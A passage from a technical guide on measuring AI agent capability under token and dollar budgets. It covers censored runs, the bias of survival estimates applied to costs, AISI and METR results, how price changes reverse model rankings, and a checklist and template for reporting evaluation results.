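The evaluator can still use the successes above $3 by labelling the curve as the share of runs that succeed within both a given cost and 10 million tokens. At $8, for example, this share is known exactly, because each run either met both limits or did not. An actor with $8 has no such token limit, so the share is a lower bound on what the actor could achieve. Counting every run that the token cap stopped below $8 as a success gives an upper bound. To get a complete curve up to $12, the evaluator has to let every run continue until it has cost $12, which means 40 million tokens for the runs with the lowest cost per token.

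### Why survival estimates fail on the dollar axis

The Kaplan–Meier estimate is a standard tool in medical statistics for handling incomplete records. Some patients are still alive when a study ends, so their survival times are censored, like runs that hit a cap. At each point in time, the method calculates the share of patients still under observation who die next, and assumes that the same share applies to patients who have left the study. Applying this method to dollars might seem to offer a way to extend the curve past $3.

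For example, an evaluator might make 100 runs on tasks that cost $0.30 per million tokens and 100 on tasks that cost $1.20 per million. In each group, 40% of runs succeed by 2.5 million tokens and 60% by the cap of 10 million, and no agent gives up.

At $3, the cheap runs have reached the cap with 60 successes, and the expensive runs have used 2.5 million tokens with 40 successes, so the overall success rate is 50%. Between $3 and $12, 20 of the remaining 60 expensive runs succeed. The Kaplan–Meier method applies the same one-third success rate to the 40 cheap runs that reached the cap without succeeding, and estimates an overall success rate of 67% at $12.

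However, the cheap runs would have needed 40 million tokens to reach $12, and no run of either kind went past 10 million. If none of the cheap runs succeeded between 10 million and 40 million tokens, the true success rate at $12 would be 60%. If another 20 succeeded, it would be 70%. The estimate is 67% in both cases because it uses no data from beyond 10 million tokens.

Health economists ran into this problem when estimating the cost of treating patients whose records were incomplete. Lin and colleagues showed in 1997 that survival methods are unsuitable for such costs, and *Linear regression analysis of censored medical costs* (Lin, 2000) restates the reason. Patients run up costs at different rates, so those with low costs when the study ends tend to be those whose final costs would also have been low. A patient's cost at censoring is therefore related to their final cost, even if the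 study ended at a random time for each patient. This violates the Kaplan–Meier method's assumption that patients who leave are representative of those who stay.

Etzioni, Feuer and colleagues (1999), in *On the use of survival analysis techniques to estimate medical care costs*, tested this with 1,000 simulated patients. The time observation ended was independent of the time of death. Half the patients cost $1 a month and half cost $10. The estimate was excellent for survival time but substantially too high for costs. When the rates were $1 and $2, the bias was slight.

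In an evaluation, tokens correspond to the patient's time and the price per token to the monthly cost, so an evaluator whose runs all have nearly the same cost per token can expect little bias. The bias also depends on the amount of censoring. *A Tutorial on Net Benefit Regression for Real-World Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* repeats the warning against using standard survival methods directly on costs, but cites the statistician Lagakos's view that the bias is likely to be very small when few records are censored.

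Leaving out the censored cases does not solve the problem. Lin analysed 3,550 ovarian cancer patients and found that those diagnosed at the most advanced stage cost $4,527 more over five years than those diagnosed at the earliest. Using only the patients with complete records reduced the estimated difference to $736.

Lin's remedy is to give more weight to complete records that had a low chance of being complete. Suppose an evaluator stops a random half of the runs at 5 million tokens to save money and lets the rest continue to 10 million. Only the longer runs can record a success at 8 million tokens, so each such success counts twice. This gives a valid estimate of success and cost within 10 million tokens. The method can't produce estimates beyond that point, because it needs at least some patients, or in this case runs, that were followed for the whole period of interest.

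### What AISI found at larger budgets

The budget can also change a trend across models. Agents in AISI's tests needed more than 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of the short cyber tasks, and the trend in the best models' time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens per task than at 2.5 million.

To compare token use with human time, AISI took the successful run by any model that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. Token use scaled as human time to the power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a human ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. AISI's rule of thumb is that a minute of human work takes thousands of tokens and an hour takes millions. This implies a steeper rise, roughly 1,000 times the tokens for 60 times the human time. Because the two estimates disagree, evaluators should not use either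 to set a precise token budget.

A fixed token cap becomes tighter as models improve and their horizons move to longer tasks. A cap of 2.5 million tokens allows 10 million tokens per hour of human work on a 15-minute task, but only 250,000 on a ten-hour task.

If the token cap were the only limit on the agents, raising it twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million, should have lengthened their horizons by a factor of 20 or more. AISI's figures for the current frontier rose by a factor of seven, from roughly 2 hours to 14. Either the agents also failed for other reasons, or typical runs need far more tokens than the successful run that used the fewest.

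The size of the 60% effect is uncertain because it depends most on the newest models, whose horizons are the hardest to measure. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task AISI tested. Only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI says it kept the cap at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, and because success rates without the cap were too high to calculate a horizon. The later estimates at 50 million tokens come from a penalised fit, which can give a finite horizon even when an agent solves nearly every task. For the newest models, that horizon may depend a good deal on the penalty.

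Results from two recent models also suggest that long tasks don't always need large budgets. With only 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in every run, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, so a smooth trend can hide a lot of variation between tasks.

Even so, the budget seems to matter more than some other choices evaluators worry about, such as which models to include. At 2.5 million tokens, AISI estimated that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which makes the trend at most about 15% steeper. The 60% difference between budgets is four times as large, though it covers a shorter period.

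### METR's smaller gains on software tasks

METR's results on software tasks suggest the opposite. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was given 32 million tokens per attempt, the most METR had used until then. The model used them productively, but the benefit was modest beyond 5 million.

A second, more direct test is to raise the token budget and measure again. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 in the Claude Code scaffold with 8 million tokens per task and, because the curve showed no clear plateau, repeated the measurement with 32 million. The preliminary time horizon barely changed.

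A curve that is still rising at the cap does not always mean that a larger budget would help. METR counts a run as a failure in its curves until the agent finishes, and it reminds agents to submit when their tokens are nearly gone. Some agents submit only then, so the score jumps just before the cap, wherever the cap is set. The plateau rule depends on this part of the curve. AISI's cyber curves should be less affected, because a run succeeds when the agent finds a hidden piece of text that proves it has solved the task.

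Cutting recorded runs short can also understate scores at small budgets and so exaggerate the gain from larger ones. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* and the discussion below it, raises this problem with METR's curves of cost against time horizon. The philosopher Toby Ord had noticed that at low cost, some horizons seemed to grow as the fifth power of the compute used. Greenblatt replied that these curves show what happens when somebody stops an agent early, and that an agent told it had a small budget might work differently and achieve more with it. Ord agreed. AISI's 60% may be exaggerated in the same way if its figures for 2.5 million tokens come from longer runs cut short.

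The evidence from AISI and METR conflicts less than it first appears. AISI also reports that raising budgets from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on public software benchmarks by about 25%. Much of that range is below the 5 million tokens at which METR's gains became modest. METR's two tests used models released by November 2025, while AISI's data extend to April 2026, and the newest models gained most. METR also warns that token counts may not be comparable between its tests, because the programming interface for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max made the scaffold use more tokens per action. Its 95% interval for that model's horizon runs from 75 minutes to almost six hours, so the test could have missed a moderate gain.

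METR's results show that more tokens don't always bring large gains. If a software agent's score rises just before the cap, the evaluator should repeat some runs with a larger cap before reporting the score as a lower bound.

Greenblatt argues that if an agent uses ten times as many tokens on a task that would take a human ten times as long, its cost relative to human labour hasn't changed. He reserves "inference scaling" for gains from spending more relative to the human cost. In AISI's data, a power of 1.0 would mean that the successful runs that use the fewest tokens need the same number per human hour at every task length. A power of 0.7 would mean that they need half as many per hour when the task is ten times as long. By that measure, the large token budgets in AISI's tests mostly go to longer tasks. An evaluator can test this by plotting cost as a share of human cost on the effort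 axis.

### A fixed-dollar budget when prices fall

AISI and METR both set their budgets in tokens. If an evaluator instead allows every model $10 per task, year after year, the number of tokens changes with the price. Suppose horizons grow by $\alpha$ doublings a year at a fixed token budget, and each doubling of the budget adds $\beta$ doublings. If prices fall to a fraction $\rho$ of their level each year, the measured trend is

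$$\alpha + \beta\log_2(1/\rho) \ \text{doublings a year}.$$

One model's horizon in AISI's tests rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours with 20 times the tokens, which makes $\beta$ about 0.6. Suppose horizons double every six months at a fixed token budget.

| Yearly change in the price per token | Doubling time with a fixed-dollar budget |
|---|---|
| None | 6 months |
| Falls by 7% | 5.8 months |
| Falls by half | 4.6 months |
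| Falls by 90% | 3 months |

The models improve equally fast in every row. A sudden price cut would make the measured horizon jump even if the model didn't change. After an 80% cut, like the one OpenAI made for o3, $10 buys five times as many tokens, and the measured horizon would rise by a factor of about 2.6.

The effect may have been small in practice, since Zhu found that list prices fell slowly. On tasks like METR's, $\beta$ may be close to zero beyond a few million tokens, in which case the price hardly matters.

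A trend fitted at a fixed dollar budget reflects both progress in the models and changes in price. Publishing how many tokens the budget bought on each date lets readers separate the two.

### Whether to continue a halted evaluation

An evaluator wants to know whether an attacker who can spend $24 per attempt would succeed in at least half of the attempts on a set of tasks. The evaluator's budget ran out after 400 runs, each capped at 10 million tokens. The agent succeeded in 177 runs (44.25%) and gave up in 163. The other 60 were censored at the cap. As in the earlier example, half the runs cost $0.30 per million tokens and half cost $1.20. Of the censored runs, 40 stopped at $3 and 20 at $12.

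The evaluator applies the plateau rule on two axes. On the dollar axis, the test has to end at $3, because the curve is incomplete above that.

| | Token axis | Dollar axis |
|---|---|---|
| Range tested | 5 to 10 million tokens | $1.50 to $3 |
| Successes at the start and end | 176 and 177 | 160 and 170 |
| Gain per tenfold increase | 0.8 points | 8.3 points |
| Result | Plateau | Still rising |

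The results differ because the expensive runs were still at an early point at $3, when they had used only 2.5 million tokens. All ten of the extra successes on the dollar axis came from them. They later levelled off too, with 84 successes by $6 and 85 by $12, so the rise on the dollar axis is no reason to expect many more from them. The main gap in the evidence is how the cheap runs would do with more tokens. An attacker with $24 could give each of them 80 million tokens, eight times as many as the evaluator did.

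Next, the evaluator can work out the possible range of the score at $24, which would stay at 44.25% if all 60 censored runs failed and reach 59.25% if they all succeeded. If the danger threshold were 60%, the evaluator could stop here, as long as runs in which the agent gave up count as failures. If it were 50%, the decision would depend on whether at least 23 of the 60 runs would succeed.

The recorded pace suggests that they would not. The last doubling of tokens produced one success, which could happen by chance even if the true average were as high as about 4.7 per doubling. Going from 10 million to 80 million tokens is three doublings, so even that rate would give only about 14 more successes. But this estimate assumes that the pace doesn't pick up, and AISI found tasks that no agent solved before 10 million tokens.

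If the evaluator saved the state of the censored runs, it can settle the question by continuing them. The cheap runs need another $21 each and the expensive ones $12, so the total is at most

$$40 \times \$21 + 20 \times \$12 = \$1{,}080.$$

The evaluator can stop sooner, after 23 successes or 38 failures, because either result settles whether the count can reach 200 out of 400. If it starts with the expensive runs and every continued run fails, it will have spent $618 by the 38th failure.

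The evaluator should continue in this case, because the token plateau was measured at budgets much smaller than the attacker's and closing the gap costs little. It should first set the two stopping points in writing. If the final count is close to 200, finishing these runs will not be enough, since chance alone makes a score from 400 runs uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way. Further money would then be better spent on new tasks, each capped at $24 from the start.

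## Comparing curves across models and scaffolds

Two agents that use the same number of tokens usually differ in cost and running time. To compare them at equal effort, an evaluator has to choose a unit of effort, and that choice can determine which agent ranks first.

### How a price cut can reverse a ranking

Suppose models A and B each gain 12 percentage points per tenfold increase in total tokens, which is roughly how scores on AISI's cyber tasks rise. At 1 million tokens, A scores 40% and B scores 46%. A costs $1 per million tokens and B costs $5.

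| Each model gets | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | 52.0% | 58.0% | B by 6 points |
| $10 | 52.0% | 49.6% | A by 2.4 points |
| $10, after B's price halves | 52.0% | 53.2% | B by 1.2 points |

At first, $10 buys 10 million tokens from A and 2 million from B. After the price cut, it buys 4 million from B, which is enough to put B ahead even though neither model has changed. If the axis showed cost at constant prices, A would keep its lead.

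If both curves have slope $b$, B leads by $d$ points at equal tokens, and B costs $r$ times as much per token, then B's lead at equal spending is

$$d - b\log_{10} r.$$

B stays ahead as long as $r$ is below $10^{d/b}$, which is about 3.2 here. If the slope were 4 points instead of 12, B could cost up to 32 times as much per token and still lead. Price therefore affects rankings most on benchmarks where extra effort still raises scores a lot.

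In a note on measures of agent ability, METR (2026) distinguishes the score at a fixed level of spending from the spending needed for a fixed score. Model B needs about a third of model A's tokens to reach any given score, so reaching it costs 58% more with B than with A at B's original price and 21% less after the price cut. Many buyers would find this cost difference easier to use than a lead of one or two points, but it can only be calculated for scores that both models can reach.

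Real curves often have different slopes, and then the ranking also depends on the budget. METR sees some reason to think new models improve most at high spending. Suppose B gains 15 points per tenfold increase in spending instead of 12. At the original prices, A leads up to about $31 and B leads above that. If B's price halves, the crossing point drops by a factor of 32, to about $1, because the two slopes are so similar.

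Leads this small are also hard to measure. If two models with success rates near 50% each attempted a separate random set of tasks, an evaluator would need about 13,000 runs per model to get a 95% margin of error of 1.2 points on the difference between them. Giving both models the same tasks reduces this number, because hard tasks then lower both scores.

### From accuracy to cost

The argument for including cost in agent rankings goes back to *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024). The paper found that a much simpler method, calling the same model several times, could outperform elaborate agents on the HumanEval benchmark's 164 short programming problems at a much lower cost.

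A model's answers vary from one call to the next, so simply making more calls can raise accuracy. An agent could therefore top a leaderboard by spending more rather than by working better. *AI Agents That Matter* concludes that every agent evaluation should control for cost. It recommends measuring cost in dollars for people choosing a product, since measures such as model size don't show what those people will pay.

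Many of the same researchers later built a leaderboard on this principle. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, for about $40,000, or less than $2 per run. Earlier work had tested four or more of these models with the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks, so it offered little basis for comparison.

The leaderboard plots accuracy against cost and marks the agents on the Pareto frontier, which are those that no other agent or mixture of agents beats at the same cost. Suppose one agent scores 40% for $100 and another scores 60% for $300. Sending half the tasks to each gives about 50% for $200, so a third agent that scores 45% for $200 is not on the frontier.

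Which models are on the frontier depends on the unit, as in the example of A and B. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier in three of eight benchmarks but on the dollar frontier in only one. It cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, compared with $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5. These models are old now, but the same thing can happen with newer ones.

This leaderboard plots what the runs actually cost, while a capability curve shows what agents achieve within a limit, so an evaluator should not put points from both on the same graph. In the earlier example of 100 runs capped at $30, the average run cost $21.95. A leaderboard based on average cost would place the 36% success rate there, while a capability curve would place it at $30.

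Kapoor and colleagues do not rank agents by speed. They ran many evaluations in parallel, so rate limits could have made the recorded times longer than ordinary users would experience.

### Why newer models score higher

A newer model's curve can be higher because it solves more tasks, solves the same tasks more reliably, or needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues separated these effects on six benchmarks. They counted a task as solvable by a model if the model solved it in at least two runs.

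Newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks and were more reliable on all but HealthBench, but they used significantly fewer output tokens per solved task on only four. Most of the improvement therefore came from higher success rates, which an evaluator would miss by comparing only the output tokens used in successful runs.

These comparisons also depend on which tasks they include. On AISI's cyber tasks, the estimates imply that the newest model used about 75% fewer output tokens per solved task than the oldest. When McFadyen and colleagues kept only the 27 of 71 tasks that every model could solve, the estimated reduction fell to about 60%. On TerminalBench, the same restriction raised the estimated reduction from about 33% to 39%.

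Bai and colleagues also compared eight models on the same 500 tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, using the same scaffold, OpenHands. On average, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. Different tokenizers may account for part of the gap.

The models ranked in much the same order by token use on the 230 tasks that all of them solved as on the 100 that none solved, so high token use was not just due to attempting harder problems. The models that used more tokens viewed and edited files more often, and about half of these actions repeated earlier ones on the same file.

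The models differed most on the tasks they failed. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used fewer than 500,000 more tokens on failed tasks than on solved ones, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more. A model that keeps working on a task it can't solve looks much worse on a leaderboard that plots total cost, but its capability curve does not change, because the wasted tokens come after its last success. Expected cost per success includes those tokens, so it is a useful addition to the curve.

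### Long runs and larger budgets

Bai and colleagues also ranked each model's four runs on a problem from cheapest to most expensive. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. The agents decided how long to work, and an agent often works longer because something has gone wrong, so a larger budget might still help despite this plateau.

In an invented example, an agent makes 100 runs:

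- In 60 runs it finds the right approach immediately and finishes within 1 million tokens. It succeeds in 48 of them, or 80%.
- In 40 runs it starts with a wrong idea and finishes at 4 million tokens. It succeeds in 16 of them, or 40%.

Long runs succeed half as often as short ones, but allowing them still raises the score. A cap of 1 million tokens would stop all the long runs and give a score of 48%, while a cap of 4 million gives 64%. Long runs do worse because they started badly, and the extra tokens let some of them succeed.

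An evaluator has to vary the budget to learn what a larger one does. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) describes an experiment that did this with agents repairing short pieces of code. Across the token caps tested, the share of problems solved ranged from 63.0% to 82.4%. The runs without an experimental cap still had a hidden limit of 40,000 tokens, and a quarter of them reached it, so agents with no limit might have done better.

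The same experiment is relevant to Greenblatt's objection that cutting a run short afterwards is different from telling the agent beforehand that its budget is small. METR explains that the two are comparable only if the agent's behaviour depends on what has already happened and not on what it expects. Mentioning a budget sometimes seemed to help, but a placebo comparison showed that the effect came from adding a sentence, not from the budget information in it. The experiment used open-weight models on small repairs and was designed to detect effects of about 10 points. Knowing the budget could matter much more on a task that takes days.

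Selection causes a similar problem in data from real users. Arena, a company that ranks AI models from people's everyday use, calculated cost per task from more than 1.7 million sessions with agents. People stay longer with models they like, and later tasks in a session cost more because the model re-reads a longer conversation. A simple average would therefore make popular models look expensive. Arena counts at most the first three tasks of each session, which reduces the bias but leaves out much of the cost of long sessions.

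Raising a model's reasoning setting does increase its effort, but Kapoor and colleagues found that accuracy stayed the same or fell in 21 of 36 comparisons. However, the higher setting for the Claude models allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so we can infer little from this result about budgets of millions of tokens.

### One long run or ten short ones

The same number of tokens can be used for one long run or several short ones. The table gives the full results of the comparison by McFadyen and colleagues, in which a task counted as solved if any of ten short runs solved it.

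| Benchmark | Total tokens | One long run | Ten short runs | Total tokens at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

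If a long run has a 40% chance of solving a task, ten independent short runs have about the same chance of solving it at least once when each has only a 5% chance. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent needs no tools and can answer quickly, a short run often has at least a 5% chance. On software tasks, an agent may have to read and test a lot of code before it can succeed, so if ten short runs all stop before that point, none of them solves the task.

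The gain on FrontierMath is tiny. Across 72 combinations of six models and twelve problems, the ten short runs solved the equivalent of two more. Three of the six models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6) did worse with short runs.

The HealthBench gain may be too large because the grader made sizeable errors, and taking the best of ten scores favours answers it scored too high. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because the grader was about as likely to score too high as too low, but that reasoning applies to average scores. Suppose an answer deserves 0.20, the pass mark is 0.38, and the grader's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.24, close to the measured value. Such an answer has a 23% chance of passing by mistake, and the chance that at least one of ten passes is 92% if the errors are independent. In practice, errors tended to occur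 on the same questions, so the true effect is smaller. Humanity's Last Exam avoids this problem because its grader almost never accepted a wrong answer.

As with repeated submission, all these gains also depend on somebody recognising the correct answer.

On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget into ten short runs, although six models are too few to establish a trend. An evaluator who uses ten short runs will therefore probably see less progress between generations than one who uses a single long run.

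Runs that use the same number of tokens can also differ in cost. In the earlier example, ten agents that took 30 steps each used slightly fewer tokens than one agent that took 100 steps. But at the same prices, the ten would cost $11.49 instead of $7.31, because they re-read less cheap cached text and write three times as much output. If the ten agents scored slightly higher, they could look better than the single agent when quality is plotted against tokens, but worse when it is plotted against dollars.

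METR points out that giving every task the same fixed budget is different from spreading the same average budget according to difficulty. An attacker with $1,000 for 100 targets could abandon the hardest targets early and spend more on the promising ones, rather than spending $10 on each. A curve based on equal caps does not show the effect of this strategy.

### One model in two scaffolds

The scaffold can change both a model's score and its cost. Kapoor and colleagues tested models with benchmark-specific scaffolds and with a generalist scaffold meant to work on many benchmarks. The specialised scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The generalist scaffold cost less in 20 of 24 comparisons.

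These results don't show which scaffold is better at equal spending. A generalist agent might catch up if it spent as much, or it might already have stopped making progress. The evaluator would need a capability curve for each scaffold to find out.

Changing the model and the scaffold together makes the result even harder to interpret. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, Kapoor and colleagues spent $171 testing GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold and $1,577 testing Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use. The two pairs differed in accuracy by two percentage points. The ninefold difference in cost doesn't show which model or scaffold is cheaper, since both changed. In these tests, Claude models did better with Browser-Use and OpenAI models with SeeAct, so using either scaffold for every model would have favoured one developer.

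*A^2E* (2026), which presents software for auditing agents, separates the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. It runs nine scaffolds with each of two models and gives every scaffold the same tasks, tools, step limit and timeout. The remaining weakness is the step limit, because one scaffold may do more work per step than another. Plotting the results against tokens or dollars as well would show whether this matters.

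A capability curve describes the combination of a model, a scaffold and a way of dividing the budget. A claim such as "Opus 4.6 solves more with 10 million tokens" is incomplete without the scaffold and the number of runs that shared the tokens. To make a claim about the model alone, evaluators should test the model with several scaffolds and show that the conclusion holds in each.

### A comparability test

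Before ranking two curves, an evaluator can check five things:

1. **Both curves cover the same range of effort.** If one curve stops at 5 million tokens and the other at 50 million, the comparison has to stop at 5 million. On an axis other than the one the evaluator capped, it has to stop even earlier, where the first censored run ends.
2. **The caps use the same unit.** A turn cap stops agents that take many small steps, while a token cap stops agents that read a lot. The evaluator should also report how often each cap stopped a run. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (2026) lowered one limit, the number of tool calls allowed in a single action, from 80 to 25, left the others alone and measured how often agents reached it. A cap that no agent reaches probably does not explain a difference in scores.
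3. **The scaffold is the same, or the report declares the difference.** This includes the number of runs and submissions, feedback, context compaction and any help from other models. In *Agent in a Bottle*, for example, agents may call the model under test for help, but those calls count toward the token budget, and no agent may call another agent's model.
4. **The ranking holds on a second axis.** If it doesn't, the report should give both results, such as "B leads at equal tokens and A leads at equal spending".
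5. **The lead is larger than the uncertainty in any conversion.** If the evaluator converted one cap from turns to tokens and the result could be wrong by a factor of two, a curve that rises by 12 points per tenfold increase could be 3.6 points too high or too low. A lead of 3 points would then mean nothing.

Two curves that fail one of these checks can still support a narrower conclusion. If only the scaffolds differ, the evaluator can rank the two complete systems but not the models inside them. If the ranges differ, the evaluator can still rank the agents at small budgets.

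The fourth check is the easiest to apply to existing data if the logs contain token counts by type. Comparisons are likely to fail it often, since Kapoor and colleagues found that performance looks very different on the token and dollar frontiers. A failure means that the answer depends on which resource the reader is short of, not that the evaluation is flawed.

### What to report with a curve

*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026), a comparison of ways for coding agents to use tools, is a good template for the results table. For each benchmark and agent, it lists the change in pass rate, cost, input tokens and output tokens side by side. It calculates cost using prices from a stated date, so anyone with the published logs can reproduce the figures. It also discloses that the pass rate excludes runs that failed because of a faulty test environment.

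The template below covers what a reader needs in order to apply the comparability test. The entries describe an invented evaluation.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | What could an actor with $20 per attempt achieve? |
| Axes | Primary: dollars at list prices on 1 October. Secondary: total tokens. Chosen before the first run |
| Model | Exact version and reasoning setting. The same model answered every call |
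| Scaffold | Name and version, tools, and a summary whenever the conversation passes 130,000 tokens |
| Allocation | One agent per run, five runs on each of 100 tasks, one submission, no feedback |
| Caps | $20 per run and three minutes per tool call. No cap on turns, tokens or total time |
| Agent's knowledge of the budget | The agent can check how much money it has left |
| How runs ended | 260 succeeded, 202 gave up or submitted a wrong answer, 38 reached the $20 cap |
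| Excluded runs | None |
| Effort used | New input, cached input and output tokens for every call, with tool charges listed separately |
| Result | 52% at $20, with an interval from resampling tasks. At most 59.6% if the 38 censored runs had continued |
| Growth at the cap | Points per tenfold increase in dollars between $10 and $20, with an interval |
| Valid range on the second axis | Complete up to 9 million tokens, where the first censored run stopped |
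| Comparisons | Which of the five checks each comparison passed |
| Not measured | Wall-clock time, because 100 runs shared one account |

Most of these entries take one line, and evaluation software already records many of them. If space is short, the caps, the number of runs that reached them and the token counts matter most, because readers cannot work these out from the score.

A count of model calls is not enough to report cost. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) gave the AgentBench paper the highest score among agent benchmarks. But it marked that paper's cost reporting as absent, because the paper stated only that the benchmark takes about 4,000 or 13,000 calls. The auditors considered giving half marks, but their rules required costs in tokens or dollars.

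Current evaluation reports often omit details that the template includes. In the review by McFadyen and colleagues, 69% of the 61 sources gave no token limit, and even more omitted limits on time, turns and cost. Of the same sources, 56% did not report the number of runs per task, and 46% did not state how many answers the agent could submit.
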